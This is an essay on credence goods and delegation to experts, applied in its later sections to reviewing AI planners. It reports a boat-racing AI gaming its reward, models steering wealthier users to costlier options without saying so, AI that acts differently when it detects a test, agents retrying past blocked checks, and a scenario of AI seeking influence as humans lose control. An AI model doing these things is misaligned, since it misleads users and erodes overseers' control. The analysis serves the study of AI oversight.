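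For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one test patient with a superficial cavity to 180 dentists. According to The Journalist's Resource, Swiss guidelines for such a cavity are to brush regularly and check it again after a year. The dentists' recommendations varied widely, and 28% recommended treatment he didn't need. Some of these recommendations may reflect caution or error, since a dentist might honestly prefer to fill a cavity early.

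**Antibiotics.** Chinese hospitals have depended on drug sales for income since the government cut their funding in the 1980s. Currie, Lin and Meng (2014) sent young, healthy test patients to doctors with flu-like complaints. Doctors prescribed antibiotics 85% of the time when the patients asked for them, but 14% of the time when the patients also said they would buy the drugs elsewhere. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) restate this result in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*.

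Doctors who sincerely thought the patients needed antibiotics, or who only wanted to give patients what they asked for, would have prescribed the drugs regardless of where the patients planned to buy them. A patient who plans to buy elsewhere may also seem more suspicious of the doctor. Currie, Lin and Meng ran further versions of the study to rule out such explanations and concluded that money was the main cause, at least for patients like these.

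The method is limited because, as Kwan and colleagues point out, test patients describe their symptoms more clearly than many real ones, can make only a single visit and can't fake conditions with visible signs. In several studies with test patients, doctors made the correct diagnosis less than half the time, so unnecessary treatment may be a mistake. It is weak evidence of cheating unless it also changes with what the expert stands to gain.

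### Insurance, guesses and second opinions

Experts charge more when someone else is paying. In an experiment published in 2016, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took computers to repair shops and told only some of the shops that an insurer would refund the bill. The average price was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it, mainly because shops supplied unnecessary parts and billed for too many hours. When the researchers asked 15 shops why insured customers pay more, most chose the answer that these customers worry less about costs.

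Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, tested the same idea in Athens taxis. Their passengers all said they didn't know the city, and half also asked for a receipt and said their employer would pay. Quartz reported that drivers were 17% more likely to overcharge these passengers, whose fares were 7% higher. The drivers added false charges, which took no extra time or petrol, rather than taking longer routes.

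Kerschbamer and colleagues tested whether customers could protect themselves by showing some knowledge. They varied what the customer told the repair shop by email before someone dropped the laptop off. The laptops made a series of beeps, which websites attributed to a fault in either the memory or the main board.

| What the customer wrote | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | €38 |
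| It is probably the memory (correct) | €45 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| It is probably the main board (wrong) | €67 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

The €67 figure excludes one bill of €450. The correct guess and the low limit made no significant difference, and about a third of the shops that received the low limit charged more than €50. The wrong guess and the high limit raised prices substantially. Shops claimed unnecessary work in 22% of those cases, compared with 7% of the others. An honest repairer might have spent extra time checking the main board, but 26 of the 30 shops surveyed said a wrong guess would not, or probably would not, lengthen the job.

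A customer who hears the beeps can't tell which guess is right. If each guess is equally likely, she can expect to pay about €56 after mentioning one, nearly 50% more than if she had said nothing.

In *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang sent pairs of test patients in China to doctors, with each pair reporting identical flu-like complaints to the same doctor. One patient in each pair asked a question that showed knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to these patients, who also spent less on drugs and heard more about side effects, although their conversations with the doctors went less well. Their knowledge bore directly on whether they needed the treatment, whereas a laptop owner who blames the memory still can't tell whether a module needs replacing. But the doctors may also have taken the question as a polite way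 of declining antibiotics.

Telling the expert about a second opinion has had little effect. Some of the Swiss dentists were told that the patient had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. They recommended unnecessary treatment only slightly less often, and the difference was not significant. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite a similar result from Bindra and co-authors (2021) for German computer repairs, where customers said they had already been to another expert. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that the shop may expect such a customer to accept its offer, because a third visit would take more of her time and probably save her little.

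These customers mentioned a second opinion but didn't get one. If 28% of dentists would recommend an unnecessary filling and they decide independently, two dentists would both recommend one only about 8% of the time. A patient who agreed to a filling only after two recommendations would avoid most unnecessary fillings, but would need a second visit and run some risk of leaving a real problem untreated.

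Online ratings were useful even though customers can't judge whether they needed a repair. In a second round in Berlin, Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same fault to 58 shops. Those with below-average ratings charged €60, and the better-rated ones charged €43. Reviewers wrote mostly about friendliness and whether the repair had worked, so honest shops may also treat customers better in other ways. Good reviews that Yelp had marked as less reliable were associated with higher prices, as one would expect if some were fake.

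### When experts are short of work

The US birth rate fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982, which left obstetricians with fewer patients. Obstetricians earned more for a caesarean than for a normal delivery. In *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, Gruber and Owings (1996) compared states over this period and found that caesarean rates rose more where births fell more. A 10% fall in births was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the caesarean rate.

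By that estimate, the fall in births added only about 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 13-point rise in the national caesarean rate, from 5.5% to over 18%. Obstetricians therefore had other reasons for most of the extra operations. A comparison between states also can't entirely rule out that mothers or medical practice changed more in the states where births fell fastest.

In an earlier version of their paper, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) used the wait for the next appointment to measure how busy each practice was, and found that dentists with free time recommended significantly more unnecessary treatment. Like a garage with idle mechanics, these dentists lose no other income by doing extra work, but they may also have more time to look for things to treat.

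Athens had about 350 taxis per 100,000 inhabitants in 2010, compared with 280 in London and 210 in Berlin, so its drivers may have had good reason to prolong a ride instead of looking for the next passenger. In car repair, Rasch and Waibel found that garages had more incentive to overcharge if they were in financial difficulty or cared little about their reputation. Schneider (2012), however, made undercover visits to garages and found little sign that concern for reputation affected mechanics' work or prices.

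### Payments from drug companies

Doctors who don't sell drugs can still gain from prescribing them, because manufacturers pay for meals, travel, talks and consulting. DeJong and colleagues (2016) found that American doctors who had accepted even one meal connected with a drug prescribed more of it than doctors who had accepted none. The meals were usually worth less than $20. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies of such payments. In 30 of them, every analysis showed that paid doctors prescribed more of the companies' drugs, and the other six had mixed results.

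Drug companies don't choose at random which doctors to take to lunch, though. Sales representatives have good reason to invite doctors who already like the drug or treat many patients who could use it. Those doctors would prescribe more of it than their colleagues even if the lunch had no effect.

Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug firms' payments and physicians' prescribing behavior in Medicare Part D*, dealt with this by tracking each doctor's prescriptions of each drug over time. Before a payment, prescriptions followed the same trend among doctors who were about to be paid and doctors who weren't. In the months after it, the paid doctors prescribed more of the drug. A company might still time its visits to match a doctor's growing interest in the drug, but then prescriptions would usually start rising before the payment.

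The harm to patients seems to have been slight. Carey and co-authors found that paid doctors moved towards somewhat less effective drugs, but the shift was too small to matter much clinically. When five major drugs lost their patents, paid doctors switched patients to cheaper generics as quickly as other doctors did. Payments may therefore mostly affect choices between similar drugs, where the doctor compromises his judgement little. Representatives also bring information, so a doctor who prescribes more of a drug after hearing about it over lunch isn't necessarily returning a favour.

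### Patients who are doctors

If experts take advantage of ignorance, patients who are doctors should get different care from other patients. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) tested this with births in California. Mothers who were doctors were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers who weren't. Choosing different hospitals or obstetricians accounted for only a quarter of this gap.

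As with the operations in Ticino, the gap alone doesn't show that obstetricians exploited the other mothers, since mothers who are doctors may be healthier or less keen on surgery. An obstetrician may also take more care with a colleague, or explain the choice better to someone who knows the medical terms.

Johnson and Rehavi's comparison between hospitals provides stronger evidence. In some Californian hospitals, obstetricians earn more from a caesarean, while in others, owned by the patients' health plans, they have little financial reason to perform one. Mothers who weren't doctors were much more likely to have a caesarean where the obstetrician earned more from it, but the type of hospital made little difference for mothers who were doctors. If doctors merely disliked surgery more than other mothers, we would expect a similar gap between the two groups in both kinds of hospital. Money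 seems to have influenced the decision mostly when the patient couldn't judge it for herself.

Later studies of other kinds of care found much less benefit from knowledge.

- Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021) compared doctors with other patients in the American military's health system. They looked at care that guidelines recommend and care that guidelines call wasteful. Doctors did only slightly better, and not on every measure.
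- Finkelstein, Persson and co-authors (2022) studied 63 guidelines on medication in Sweden. Patients without a doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. Doctors and their close relatives did so 3.8 percentage points *less* often than similar patients.

These results don't contradict the Californian ones. A Swedish doctor doesn't sell the drugs he prescribes, so he has little to gain from a patient's ignorance. Doctors and their families may also depart from a guideline because they know it fits their case badly, or because they overrate their judgement. The Swedish results suggest that ignorance isn't the main reason patients fail to follow guidelines, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the expert earns more from one treatment than another.

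### How many cheat, and why others don't

| Service | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, Greek-speaking passenger | Fare too high for the distance | About 5% |
| Taxi, foreigner | Fare too high for the distance | About 20% |
| Laptop, wrong guess or high limit | Claim of unnecessary work | 22% |
| Dentist | Unnecessary treatment recommended | 28% |
| Chinese doctor, who may profit from the drug | Antibiotics prescribed on request | 85% |
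| Chinese doctor, patient will buy elsewhere | Antibiotics prescribed on request | 14% |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, but apart from the doctors who could profit from the drug, most experts behaved well when a customer could hardly have caught them. Balafoutas and colleagues cite an official estimate that more than half of American spending on car repairs is unnecessary, but such an estimate also includes repairs due to honest mistakes or excessive caution. The students who played sellers in the 2011 laboratory market, who had no licence to lose and could not be the subject of complaints, were far less honest than the Athens drivers and overcharged 88% of the time when no rule stopped them.

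Dishonesty also seems to be concentrated among some experts. According to *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020), some taxi drivers almost never take detours, while those who take longer detours also take them more often. Cultural attitudes may explain part of the difference. If dentists are similar, a 28% rate means some dentists regularly recommend too much treatment, not that every dentist does so about a quarter of the time. In that case, a patient who has found an honest dentist has good reason to stay with them.

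Arrow thought that professional ethics did much of what contracts could not. The field experiments only partly support this. Most drivers were honest even though they take no medical oath. Medical ethics didn't stop Chinese doctors from prescribing antibiotics when they could profit from it. China's health ministry separated hospital doctors' pay from drug sales in 2010 and set limits on antibiotic prescriptions in 2011, but *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* describes these reforms as not proven effective. Most of the reforms didn't apply to private clinics, where doctors often charge nothing for a consultation and earn most of their income from what they sell.

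Norms may matter more when an expert has no excuse for breaking them. Experts cheated most often when the customer gave them an excuse by asking for antibiotics, blaming the main board or mentioning that an insurer would pay. An excuse makes it easier for an expert to think well of himself, but it also makes a complaint less likely, so these experiments don't show whether experts without an excuse were held back by conscience or by fear of a complaint. The drivers in Athens had an opportunity to overcharge foreigners but no excuse for it, and about four in five of the foreigners still paid the correct fare for the distance.

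## How the predictions change as the expert's knowledge advantage grows

In the standard model, the more an expert knows that the principal doesn't, the more she should leave to him, because the model assumes that his bias stays the same however much he knows. But the Athens taxi drivers and Californian obstetricians seem to have taken more advantage of people who knew less, which might suggest leaving less to an expert as his knowledge advantage grows.

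### A wider range of states

In the knee example, let the state lie between 0 and L instead of 0 and 1, with every value still equally likely. The larger L is, the more the expert knows that the principal doesn't. Anything neither of them knows adds the same amount to the principal's expected loss under every arrangement, so it doesn't affect how the arrangements compare. The calculations with L below extend the knee example and don't come from published work.

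If she decides alone, she picks L/2 and expects to lose L²/12. If he decides, she loses b² whatever L is. If she listens and then decides, each interval is still 4b longer than the one before, but the lengths now add up to L. With N intervals, her expected loss is

L²/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

N can be as large as the condition 2bN(N − 1) < L allows. When L is large compared with b, the largest N has N² of about L/(2b). Each of the two terms is then about bL/6, so their sum is about bL/3. The exact figures for b = 0.1 are as follows.

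| Range L | She decides alone | She listens | He decides | Listening compared with delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 3 times the loss |
| 10 | 8.33 | 0.330 | 0.010 | 33 times |
| 100 | 833 | 3.33 | 0.010 | 333 times |

Advice becomes more useful as L grows. Listening to the expert removes 63% of the loss from deciding alone when L is 1, and 96% when L is 10, but delegation removes almost all of it. Limits on the expert's discretion also matter less as L grows. The best cap is L − b, which lowers the decision-maker's loss from b² to b² − (4/3)b³/L. That is a reduction of 13% when L is 1 and about 1% when L is 10.

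These results assume that the expert's bias, b, stays fixed. A problem with L = 10 and b = 0.1 is the same as one with L = 1 and b = 0.01, measured in different units. Every loss is a hundred times larger in the first problem, but the ranking is the same because it depends only on b/L. So assuming that an expert knows ten times as much with the same bias is equivalent to assuming that he is ten times better aligned, relative to what is at stake.

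A surgeon's bias toward slightly more surgery might well stay the same as he learns to distinguish more conditions, but a fund manager who always wants to invest a tenth more than his client does becomes more biased as the sums grow. If b is always 0.1L, delegation is still best, by the same factor of three, but her loss from it is now 0.01L² instead of a fixed amount. If b grows faster than L, delegation eventually becomes worse than deciding alone.

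### A small chance of an enemy

Suppose now that with probability p the expert is an enemy, who picks whichever action between 0 and L is worst for her. He picks 0 when the state is in the upper half of the range and L when it is in the lower half. The distance between his action and her ideal is then anywhere from L/2 to L, with every value equally likely, so her expected loss from an enemy is

(2/L) ∫ x² dx = (7/12)L², with x running from L/2 to L

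Before she knows which kind of expert she has, her expected loss from delegating is

(1 − p)b² + (7/12)pL²

With b = 0.1 and L = 1, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enemy raises this loss by only about 6%. At L = 10, the same chance makes the loss nearly seven times as large, and at L = 100, more than five hundred times as large. When L is large, the friend's bias hardly matters, so delegation beats deciding alone only if (7/12)p is less than 1/12, that is, if the chance of an enemy, p, is below 1/7.

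That threshold applies to full discretion, and limits become valuable again when the expert may be an enemy. Let L be 1, ignore the friend's small bias, and suppose she permits only actions between c and 1 − c. Writing h for 1/2 − c, her expected loss is

(1 − p)(2/3)c³ + p(1/12 + h/2 + h²)

If p is 10%, the best c is about 0.24. Her loss is then 0.036, compared with 0.058 under full discretion and 0.083 if she decides alone. With the best limits, some delegation is worthwhile as long as p is below 1/2.

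She doesn't need to hand over the decision to get this result if a friend shares her goals exactly. She can follow any recommendation between c and 1 − c, and move anything more extreme to the nearer limit. An enemy then always recommends one of the extremes, so a moderate recommendation must come from a friend. At the best c, the nearer limit is also her best choice after an extreme recommendation, since it may have come from an enemy. Fudenberg and Liang's doctor limits the harm in a similar way, by choosing how many patients the AI's report can affect.

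### When the principal learns something herself

A principal could instead try to narrow the knowledge gap by doing her own research. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) shows that this can leave her worse off, because the expert may respond by telling her less.

In one example, the state is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the expert wants a choice ⅓ higher than the principal does. If the principal has no information of her own, she can still learn from the expert whether the state is 0. She chooses 0 if it is and ¾ if it isn't. An expert who has seen 0 wants ⅓, which is closer to 0 than to ¾, so he has no reason to hide what he saw. The principal's expected loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

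Now she gets a private signal that matches the state 70% of the time and is never off by more than one step. Suppose the state is 0, the expert claims that it is higher, and she believes him. With probability 0.7 her signal is 0, so she concludes that the state is ½ and chooses ½. With probability 0.3 her signal is ½, and she chooses 0.65. Both choices are closer to what he wants than ¾ was. His expected loss is about 0.050 if he lies and 0.111 if he tells the truth, so he lies. She can then no longer believe anything he says, and relying on her signal alone gives her an expected loss of 6/85, or about 0.071.

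The decision-maker's own information pulls her towards the truth, so the expert can exaggerate without the risk that she will go much too far. The pull is strongest when his message is vague, because she then relies more on what she knows. Moreno de Barreda calls this the information effect. A risk effect works in the other direction, because he can no longer predict exactly what she will do, which makes vague messages less attractive to an expert who dislikes uncertainty. With squared losses, the information effect is strong enough that the expert tells her nothing useful if he is sufficiently biased, or if he is biased at all and her information is accurate enough.

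If her own signal is accurate enough, it makes up for what the expert no longer tells her. An earlier version of the paper, Moreno de Barreda (2010), gives figures for a state between 0 and 1, a bias of 0.05 and a signal with normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the expert still reports one of three intervals, but the boundaries between them drop from 0.13 and 0.47 without a signal to 0.09 and 0.39 with one. If the standard deviation is below about 0.09, he reveals nothing. She is better off with the signal than without it only if the standard deviation is below about 0.17. To do as well as she would by giving him full discretion, where her loss is 0.0025, she would need a standard deviation of about 0.05.

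The result holds for only some kinds of knowledge. In a model by Lai (2014), the principal knows whether the state is above or below a cut-off. The expert tells her less, but she always gains on average. In other models, the principal can use what she knows to check the expert's honesty, or the two know different things that are useful only in combination. A very risk-averse expert may tell a partly informed principal more than an uninformed one.

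### When she doesn't know what he could do

So far, the principal has known every action the expert could take and lacked only the facts needed to choose between them. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who is unaware of some of the actions. Before learning the state, the expert decides which of these unknown actions to tell her about. She can then permit only the actions she knows about.

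In the knee example with b = 0.1, a fully informed patient would let the surgeon perform any operation up to 0.9. Suppose she knows of no operations close to 0.9. The surgeon tells her about every operation up to about 0.82 and from about 0.98 upward, but not about those in between. She can now only stop him at 0.82 or permit 0.98 as well. Both are equally far from her preferred limit of 0.9, so she is willing to permit 0.98, and he uses it for every knee above 0.8. Her expected loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0095, which is still less than the 0.0100 under full discretion.

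He hides the moderate options to get a more extreme one approved. If she had already known about 0.9, he would have had no reason to hide any. The trick would also fail if she could permit "anything up to 0.9" without knowing which operations existed. Auster and Pavoni cite survey data from about 1,400 Italian investors that fit the prediction. Less knowledgeable investors reported being offered fewer products, which they perceived as more extreme. These are the investors' own reports, so they don't show what advisers deliberately left out.

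The patient could let the surgeon propose an unlisted operation after he has examined the knee. If she knew all the options, she would infer the exact state of her knee from his choice and correct for his bias. But if she has only just heard of the operation, she can't compare it with the others he might have proposed, so she learns less and agrees more often. Allowing such proposals helps her on average if he would have told her about the same options at the start anyway, because he can then propose operations he left out. But he may now withhold more options at the start. With b = 0.1, she gains from allowing such proposals only if she already knows of an operation within about 0.12 of 0.9.

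Her losses stay small because she lists what the surgeon may do. If she instead listed what he must not do, he could choose any action she hadn't thought of, and would have no reason to tell her about it. If he might be an enemy, (7/12)L² would no longer be an upper limit, because the worst action might lie well outside the range she had in mind.

### Any decision or a particular kind of decision

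The table for b = 0.1 covers only one kind of decision, for which delegation looks very attractive. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when a principal should be willing to hand over every decision she might face. They prove that, under some technical conditions, she should do so only if the agent shares every preference between options that she would have after learning his beliefs and goals.

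The condition is so strict because a single disagreement violates it. Suppose the only operations available are 0.9 and 1.1. The patient prefers 0.9 for every knee, but a surgeon with a bias of 0.1 chooses 1.1 when the state is above 0.9. She shouldn't let him choose between these two, although she gains by letting him choose from the whole range.

The principal can tolerate much more misalignment if she considers only the decisions she is likely to face. Herrmann and colleagues say she should weigh the agent's goals against his accuracy and his *reach*, the problems and options he has access to. In one of their examples, a principal comes across boxes that she can open or leave shut. Each box contains one of several equally likely payoffs, and she gets nothing if she leaves it shut.

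| Box | Possible payoffs | Average | Worth to her | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | 0, left shut | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Agent only |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Agent only |

If she faces each of the first three boxes equally often, she expects 2/3, or about 0.67, on her own. An agent with the same goals and beliefs who faces all five equally often gets her an average of 9.5/5 = 1.9. Even if he kept 1 for himself each time, she would average 0.9, which is still more than she expects alone.

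But wider reach can also do harm. Suppose the agent also finds a sixth box, which he opens because he gains from it, although she loses x. She now expects (9.5 − x)/6 before paying him anything, which is less than 0.67 if x is above 5.5. To decide whether to delegate, she therefore needs to know what kinds of problems his reach will bring, and she may know less about this the further his abilities exceed hers. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn from experience whether delegating benefits her, but point out that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

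### The dispute over very capable agents

Scholars still apply agency theory to AI. For example, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it and the common law of agency to analyse AI agents that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Scholars agree less about whether the theory gives us reason to fear very capable agents.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that smarter agents don't in themselves make agency problems worse. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals ever more effectively, some seek influence for its own sake, and people gradually lose control. Hanson saw this as a claim about *agency rents*, the extra income agents earn because others can't see everything they know and do. He thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in line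 with the activity itself, so a principal who gets twice as much from her agents also loses twice as much. Economists had found that agency problems are harder when more is hidden from the principal or when outcomes are noisier, but not when agents are smarter, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the predicted losses still tend to be modest.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running the kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable advisers, and he put the burden of argument on those who think AI is different.

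A loss that is proportional to the value at stake can still exceed that value. In the model with L, the expert's knowledge could save the principal at most L²/12, which is one measure of the value at stake. When b is 0.1L, she loses 12% of that value by delegating, whatever L is, as Hanson would expect. When the expert may be an enemy and L is large, her loss is also proportional to that value, but the proportion is 7p. If p is above 1/7, she loses more than 100% of the value and would do better without the expert.

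A principal who knew p would not delegate in that case. Agents can make her worse off than she would be alone only if she misjudges them, overlooks something they can do, or cannot manage without them. Most agency models exclude the first two possibilities by assuming that she reasons perfectly and knows every available action. The modest losses in these models are therefore weak evidence about agents who can do things their principals have never thought of. Economists could add an unforeseen and disastrous action to a model, but the disaster would follow almost directly from that assumption, so we couldn't learn from the model how likely it was.

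Few models feature a principal who reasons less well than her agent. One way to build such a model is to treat whatever the agent can work out and the principal can't as his private information. Greater intelligence then has the same effect as a larger L, and whether it hurts the principal again depends on b and p. The model doesn't determine how b and p change as the agent becomes more capable. This is also a weakness in the case made by Hanson's opponents, which assumes a fixed p rather than deriving it from the agent's ability.

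The theory also usually assumes that courts will enforce contracts and that an agent can't act outside his delegation set. These assumptions are reasonable for a procurement manager, but they may fail for an agent more powerful than the institutions meant to restrain him. People might stop using agents they couldn't hold to an agreement, but only if they noticed the problem. Even if agents earn only ordinary rents, agency models don't cover what agents might later do with the wealth and influence they accumulate. Hanson accepted that AI systems might eventually control most capital, but treated this as an older and separate worry.

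If the neighbouring kingdom hires much cleverer advisers, the child ruler may have to do the same. She may also have to leave more and more decisions to them, because she can no longer follow the competition between the two kingdoms. Each adviser might be worth hiring, yet both rulers could end up with less control than if neither had hired one.

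## Whether AI systems that propose plans fit the models

In the models, a wider knowledge gap makes delegation more attractive only if the expert's bias stays small and the expert is unlikely to be an enemy. The person who must approve or reject an AI system's plans, here called the *reviewer*, cannot judge either condition from the system's capability and so needs evidence about how such systems behave. The recent evidence mostly concerns coding agents, shopping assistants and chatbots, so extending it to planners far more competent than their reviewers takes some guesswork.

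### Where a bias would come from

A surgeon has his own interests before he meets a patient, but an AI system gets its goal from its designer. In principle, then, the system and its designer have the same goal, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A conflict arises when the goal the designer wrote down differs from what people value. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets that earned points without finishing the race.

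Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such a reward to an incomplete contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, for example, doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas. People leave gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting is expensive, or because a court couldn't verify the facts. Designers of rewards face similar obstacles, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider misspecified rewards routine and largely unavoidable. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people, but an AI system has no such help unless its designers find a way to build it in.

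Unlike the surgeon's constant b, this kind of bias may vary from task to task. It could be zero on tasks the designer thought about and large on those he didn't. A long record of good plans for ordinary tasks would then be weak evidence that a plan for an unusual task is good.

The provider's commercial interest is another possible source, and the one most like a surgeon's fee. A company that earns commission on bookings could train or instruct its assistant to favour expensive ones. An assistant may also favour expensive options when nobody has asked it to.

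### Recommendations that followed the user's wealth

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as personal assistants that recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes from catalogues of 200 fixed-price options each. The researchers invented 32 users who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, and gave the assistants access to their profiles or emails. Rich and poor users made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable data.

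The table shows how much more the recommended options cost on average for wealthy users than for poor ones.

| Model | Insurance, per month | Flights | Flights, when users asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $284 | $198 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $217 | $177 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $191 | $107 | $21 |

These gaps don't measure b, because a wealthy traveller may well prefer a better seat. The gaps in the last column are harder to justify, because those users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The models' responses rarely mentioned that factors besides price had influenced the recommendations.

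A user could not correct for the tilt by subtracting a fixed amount, because its size depended on what the model had read. The gap for flights was $248 when Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two emails, but $59 when it could read the whole inbox. With subject lines alone, no model showed a significant gap. Hiding the user's finances removed most of the gap, whereas hiding her employment increased GPT-5.5's gap for insurance by 40%. Asking another company's model might not expose the tilt, since models from different companies tended to steer the same users towards expensive options.

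Priyanshu and colleagues used artificial users and catalogues, and nobody earned a commission, so they did not test for commercial bias. But they found a problem that a provider earning a commission might be slow to correct.

### Rerunning, retraining and penalties

Researchers had to send passengers on 348 rides to detect cheating by Athens taxi drivers. Priyanshu and colleagues ran about 325,000 tests on AI systems and could change one fact about the user while keeping everything else the same. A user can do this on a small scale by asking for a recommendation before and after she gives the assistant access to her emails. In one case, the recommendation changed from a $91 economy ticket to a $601 business-class one. A surgeon who already knows that his patient is insured can't be tested this way, because he can't forget it.

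A reviewer can also start several fresh copies of a planner and tell only some of them that she will discount their estimates. If those copies give higher estimates than the others, the planner behaves like the biased surgeon rather than the one who misreads scans. The result applies to every copy of the model under similar conditions. But comparing runs doesn't reveal a bias that is the same in all of them, so she needs an outside standard to notice that a planner always favours its maker's products. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently in it.

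Developers can change an AI system's objective, which a patient cannot do with her surgeon. But developers can correct only the faults that someone has found, and the reviewer usually has to ask them to do it.

Penalties fall mostly on the company that makes the model, because the model itself has no money or licence to lose. The company can be sued or lose customers, and it can respond by retraining or withdrawing the model. The usual theory of penalties and reputation therefore fits the relation between the public and the company better than the one between the reviewer and the model.

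Spot-checking just over 10% of cases was enough to stop the surgeon from lying, because he feared an $18,000 penalty. If a planner's training hasn't made it respond to the risk of being caught, checking 10% of its plans catches at most 10% of the bad ones. The rest go through unless the developer uses the results to correct the model.

### Whether reviewers can judge a plan

Reviewers can judge AI work well when they know the subject independently. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help and wrote two papers. The unpublished papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1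 out of 6.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The sample was only two papers, and the agent was weaker than the reviewers at this kind of research. The study therefore shows how independent knowledge can help a reviewer, but not how she would fare against a planner who knows more than she does.

An AI system that proposes a plan could also argue for it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy questions in text chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the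 debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limited version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

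Listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much they thought the other side had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, but a reviewer normally has to decide long before that. A reviewer may be more expert and more suspicious than a paid survey participant. But even among listeners who already knew more about an issue, AI was more persuasive than people, though the difference was smaller.

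Reviewers may not look closely at proposals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run individual commands, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Approving 97% of commands isn't necessarily careless, because most commands are harmless. A plan may be easier to compare with what the user wanted, and some rejections may only be requests for changes.

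A test with planted commands gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the "approval fatigue" the company had described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

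Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, models an agent whose output outgrows a fixed capacity to review it. Suppose a reviewer can read 20 changes a day and spots 80% of the faulty ones she reads. If the agent makes 20 changes a day, she catches 80% of the faulty ones. At 200 a day she catches 8%, and at 2,000 a day 0.8%. Gholinejad proposes that people review the standing decisions that changes must follow, and that software check every change against them.

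### Predictions for a reviewer

**Independent information.** A reviewer who knows only what the planner tells her will add little if its plans are usually better than the default. Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, she does best to approve almost everything. A second check also adds little if it catches the same mistakes as the first. In Anthropic's test, the automated check alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. People refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

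A veto is only as useful as the default, which is the outcome that follows a rejection. In the standard models the default is fixed, but a rejected AI planner can usually try again. When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, the agent often tries another approach, and the user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A planner with unlimited attempts could keep searching for a plan that passes, so the models' prediction holds only if rejections eventually lead to a known outcome.

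That outcome must also still be available when she is asked. If the agent has already sent the payment, her refusal can't stop it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents and found clear records of the agents' actions in 37, but a clear account of where someone could stop the agents in only 6. The developers may have had controls that they didn't describe.

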